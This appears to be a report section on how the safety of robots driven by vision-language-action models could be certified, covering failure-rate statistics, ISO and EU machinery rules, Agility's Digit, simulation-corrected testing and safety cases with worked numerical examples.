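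Using a fleet assumes that the robots fail independently, but 1,000 copies of the same model have the same weaknesses. If none of their warehouses has a glass door, testing there won't show what the robot does in front of one, however long it runs. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker, who picks the conditions in which the robot fails.

### How safety controllers reach such low rates

Machine builders already work with failure rates this low. ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a control system that keep people safe, grades them from performance level a to e, the most reliable. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, level d means the chance of a dangerous failure is between 0.00001% and 0.0001% per hour, or at most one in a million.

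Engineers calculate a controller's rate of dangerous failure from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by running it for three million hours. In an invented example, two separate channels can each stop the motors. Each channel fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours on average, and a technician tests both every 1,000 hours and repairs any fault. The chance that both fail within the same interval is about (1,000/100,000)² = 0.0001, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 2% of a channel's failures also disable the other one, these shared failures add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour falls within level d.

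The calculation works because relays and chips break at rates that their manufacturers have measured. A VLA fails when it receives an input that it handles badly, rather than by wearing out, and a second copy would fail on the same input. No manufacturer has a figure for how often glare will make it mistake a hand for a cup. For ordinary software, engineers rely on a strict process of specifying, reviewing and testing each function, but a VLA's behaviour comes from its training data and has no such specification. Engineers can assign a performance level much more easily to a simple controller next to the model than to the model itself.

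### New models and new settings

Trials provide evidence about one model in one kind of setting. Suppose a model has worked for three million hours without a dangerous failure, and the developer replaces it with a version that acts differently in only 0.1% of working hours. If the new version fails dangerously once per 100 of those changed hours, it adds

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ failures per hour

which is ten times the limit that the old trials had established. A short test would probably miss this, because the changed situations are so rare.

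A new setting can matter even more. Suppose the robot's only weakness is that it fails to stop for one in 1,000 people who step out in front of it. In a warehouse where someone steps out once per 1,000 hours, it has one dangerous failure per million hours. In a busy kitchen where someone steps out ten times an hour, the same robot with the same software has one every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

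Developers also replace models faster than anyone could test them this way. A fleet of 100 robots working continuously would take almost three and a half years to collect three million hours. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be wrong about the real robot. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which roboticists have applied to robot policies since 2025, uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The researchers repeat each real trial in the simulator with the same objects and starting positions. They then calculate

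estimate = R + w(S_all − S_paired)

where R is the success rate in the real trials, S_paired is the simulated success rate in the same situations, and S_all is the simulated success rate over a much larger set. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the simulator predicts real results.

In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 82% of 50 real trials. In simulation, it succeeds in 92% of the same 50 situations and 90% of 2,000 others, so the 50 situations were slightly easier than usual. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 82 + 0.5 × (90 − 92) = 81%.

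The number of real trials that simulation can replace depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real outcomes. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated trials, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with real trials alone. For the same precision, the developer needs 25% fewer real trials if ρ is 0.5 and 81% fewer if ρ is 0.9.

This helps measure success rates, but it helps much less with rare injuries. If the simulator and the real robot agree in all 50 paired trials, then by the formula for faultless trials they could still disagree in up to 5.8% of situations, any of which could be dangerous. A simulator that leaves out how a wet glass slips will never show the robot dropping one for that reason, however many trials it runs.

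### What the robot standards cover

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, and the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation for a particular job. The new Part 1 adds cybersecurity requirements, divides robots into two classes for the reliability of their safety functions, and includes a test of the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. It also covers functions that help people and robots share a space, such as limiting the robot's force or slowing it as someone approaches.

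The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, can count as collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a sponge in its gripper may be dangerous with a knife. This is a problem for a robot run by a language model, because every new instruction can change the application. The standard also assumes a workplace closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult, so it doesn't cover a robot in someone's home.

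A factory arm can usually be made safe by stopping it and cutting its power, but a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over without power. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so it still has to go through a wider consultation before publication. The standard excludes homes and places open to the public, and ISO plans to cover the installation of these robots in a second part.

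### European law

Standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably includes most of the robots in the experiments on VLAs. For other machines, several of its requirements concern the failures that those experiments measured:

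- where the risks call for it, the control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard;
- a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that works autonomously must stay within its "defined task and movement space";
- software that provides safety functions in such a machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year;
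- the machine must not drop or throw anything it is holding.

Researchers have published so many attacks that use printed patches that a manufacturer could hardly call them unforeseeable. But the law requires the manufacturer to prevent hazards, not task failures, so a fence or a good filter could be enough.

The Regulation requires the manufacturer to assess a machine's risks, remove or reduce them, and tell users about any that remain. It doesn't require proof that the machine is harmless. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

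Manufacturers can carry out this assessment themselves for most machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. When such a component is built into a machine, the outside assessor checks only the component. This category could include a filter that uses a neural network to find obstacles. It seems not to include a VLA that only chooses the robot's movements, as long as a conventional controller provides the safety functions.

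Whether it does depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define. Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume, so it may not be limited to software that keeps learning after its sale. Most VLAs have fixed weights when they run, so developers will need an official interpretation.

Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A planned update that replaces the VLA could therefore fall outside this definition, even though most of the evidence from earlier trials would no longer apply. However, the original risk assessment must cover hazards from foreseeable changes in a self-evolving system.

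The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to add requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed these requirements and changed how they will apply to machines. The new timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses of AI |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain other products |
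| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The last row is the relevant one for most robots. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover problems such as unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack, but they will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until there are standards for those requirements, manufacturers can follow the ones written for the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standards, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

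Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves machinery without AI-specific legal duties for two years, and that standards can't replace protections missing from the law. This criticism is fair for training data and quality management. But the claim that the Machinery Regulation has no comparable duties goes too far, because the regulation's rules on defined tasks, records and malicious interference already apply to some learned systems.

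### What testing bodies have approved so far

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a regulator or testing body approving an LLM or a VLA as the part of a robot that keeps people safe. Humanoids using Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz as part of a pilot, which is not an approval. A robot that contains such a model can still get approval if other safeguards protect people.

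Digit, a humanoid that moves containers in warehouses, is one example. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, the robot passed a field evaluation at a customer's site, carried out by a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Such an evaluation covers mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards, and applies only to that site. In its safety documents, Agility doesn't name the model that runs Digit, so the robot isn't a clear case of an approved VLA either.

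Digit relies on conventional equipment for safety, and Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company arrived at it. By the third generation, the robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new danger because the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot. This controller can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision, and it brings the robot to a controlled stop before the power goes off. heise online reports that it has functions at performance level d. Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit at a customer's site works behind physical barriers.

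The next Digit is meant to work at a safe distance from people, without barriers. It has to detect them, using a system that runs on NVIDIA hardware. Approval would then depend partly on AI, though on a much narrower task than a VLA's. Engineers can state exactly what a person detector should do and count how often it fails, whereas nobody can write a complete list of correct movements for "tidy the kitchen".

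Before seeking final certification, the companies plan to have NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory check Digit's software, AI and cybersecurity against standards including ISO 13849 (Quartz, 2026). The certification bodies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions accept the laboratory as part of their process. NVIDIA would then be inspecting a robot that uses its own safety hardware. NVIDIA quotes the head of the US standards institute ANSI as confirming that the laboratory is competent and impartial, but the later decision by an independent body will be better evidence.

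### The case that full certification is out of reach

Some researchers doubt that anyone could ever guarantee the safety of such a robot in every respect. One reason, as Huang and colleagues note, is that nobody can list all the ways it could do harm, because the harm depends on the surroundings. If a home contains 1,000 objects and a robot can do 20 things with one object to another, such as put it on top or pour it in, there are about 20 million combinations. Most are harmless, but someone would have to find the harmful ones, and which ones are harmful can change when the hob is hot or a child is in the room.

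Ramnauth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their work on AI systems for autism therapy and for calming pupils in schools. They say a safeguard can cover many kinds of behaviour weakly or a few kinds strongly. Their framework checks each proposed action against rules while the system runs, but they say it gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the system can only estimate the state of the interaction and because social norms are hard to turn into exact rules. People also disagree about what counts as safe, though less so in a factory, where most agree that a robot should not crush a hand.

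Another reason is that a proof concerds a mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong. This can lead to accidents that Or calls silent failures, in which the software approves an action that is unsafe in the real world, or approves it without enough evidence, and nothing crashes or raises an alarm. In one of Or's examples, a warehouse robot has an outdated map that doesn't show a pallet. A word filter accepts the instruction because it is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the movement because the route is clear on the map.

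Or's remedy is to approve an action only if it is safe in every state the robot might be in, as some filters do to allow for sensing errors. But the set of possible states is itself an estimate. If the map is a week old and the set allows for only a few centimetres of error, the pallet's true position lies outside the set, and the proof does not show that the action is safe in the actual warehouse.

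Open-ended instructions make a robot harder to certify. Ramnauth and colleagues note that training for safe behaviour samples only a small part of an effectively unlimited range of interactions. Trials of a robot have the same limitation, and a mathematical certificate can't easily cover the rest because there is no good measure of distance between instructions. Open-ended instructions also pose a legal problem, because a robot sold as able to do whatever its owner asks has no obvious "defined task".

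These arguments are convincing that nobody can guarantee a robot will never harm anyone, whatever people ask it to do. They are weaker as arguments against approving robots, because regulators have never required such a guarantee. Regulators accept forklifts, for example, without proof that they can't hurt anyone, but only for certain work, with trained drivers, known limits and a remaining risk that they consider tolerable.

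### Limiting the job and naming the hazards

The practical response is to limit where the robot works and what it does. Agility says it first asked what the robot should be safe for, where, and for whom. It chose factories and warehouses because it could check its assumptions about the people and spaces there, and it expects to need far more evidence before its robots work in shops or homes. But customers then lose part of what makes a language model attractive, the robot's ability to take on jobs that nobody planned.

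A developer can keep more of this flexibility by limiting the robot's body instead of its vocabulary. Suppose the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kg and a separate controller limits it to 0.25 m/s. Its kinetic energy is then at most

½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 joules

whatever the instruction, compared with 2 joules at 1 m/s. This limit needs no list of acceptable sentences. But it assumes that the arm holds nothing sharp, hot or toxic, so the developer also has to control which objects are within reach.

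Researchers who work on proofs offer a similar reply. Corsi, Kim and Fox, like Hafez and colleagues, certify robots only against named hazards, such as driving into a wall, so neither team has to define every possible harm. Their certificates become useful for approval when someone shows that the rules cover the main dangers of a particular job and that the assumptions hold there.

### Safety cases

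The whole robot can be certified with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with a proof, a test or a design feature. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

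Suppose a company wants to let a VLA-controlled arm pack boxes next to its workers. The claim to be certified is that the arm will not seriously injure anyone in the packing area.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops when someone comes too close | Laser scanner and controller at performance level d | A shelf that hides people from the scanner |
| The VLA cannot change the speed limit | The limit is in a separate controller | An update that connects the two |
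| The arm never extends past a marked line | Mathematical certificate for a small control module | A wrong reading from a joint sensor |
| The arm handles nothing sharp | Only closed boxes enter the area | A worker who leaves a knife on the belt |
| The VLA rarely moves towards a person | 300 hours of trials | A new version of the model |

Dividing the claim also makes the statistics much more manageable. Suppose the goal is again fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The company first shows, with 300 hours of trials without such an event, that the VLA moves dangerously towards a person less than once per 100 hours. It then stages 30,000 dangerous approaches, and the safety system stops all of them, which shows that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Together, these give

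0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour

At one staged approach per minute, all this takes about 800 hours instead of three million. Each part has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%. When a new model arrives, the company may have to repeat only the first 300 hours, if the staged approaches covered the kinds of dangerous movement the new model makes.

The multiplication is valid only if the safety system works as well during the VLA's real errors as it did in the staged tests. Suppose half of the VLA's dangerous movements happen in glare, and the safety system also relies on a camera and misses one in ten people in glare. The rate is then at least

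0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per hour

or 500 times the target. A safety case for a VLA therefore depends heavily on separate sensors and on testing the model and its filter together.

A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, a review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case. An outside assessor who looks for missing hazards can reduce this problem. For a VLA, that assessor should also be allowed to design new patches and instructions to attack the finished robot.

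Some of the evidence will come only after the robots start work. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would accumulate 20 million hours a year. At one dangerous failure per million hours, it would have about 20 such failures a year, enough to show whether the original estimate was roughly right. Agility proposes monitoring its robots in use for underperforming models and unanticipated conditions. The requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. For a new model, the people working next to the robots would bear the risk while this evidence accumulates, which is a strong reason to start with the robots behind barriers and remove the barriers in stages.
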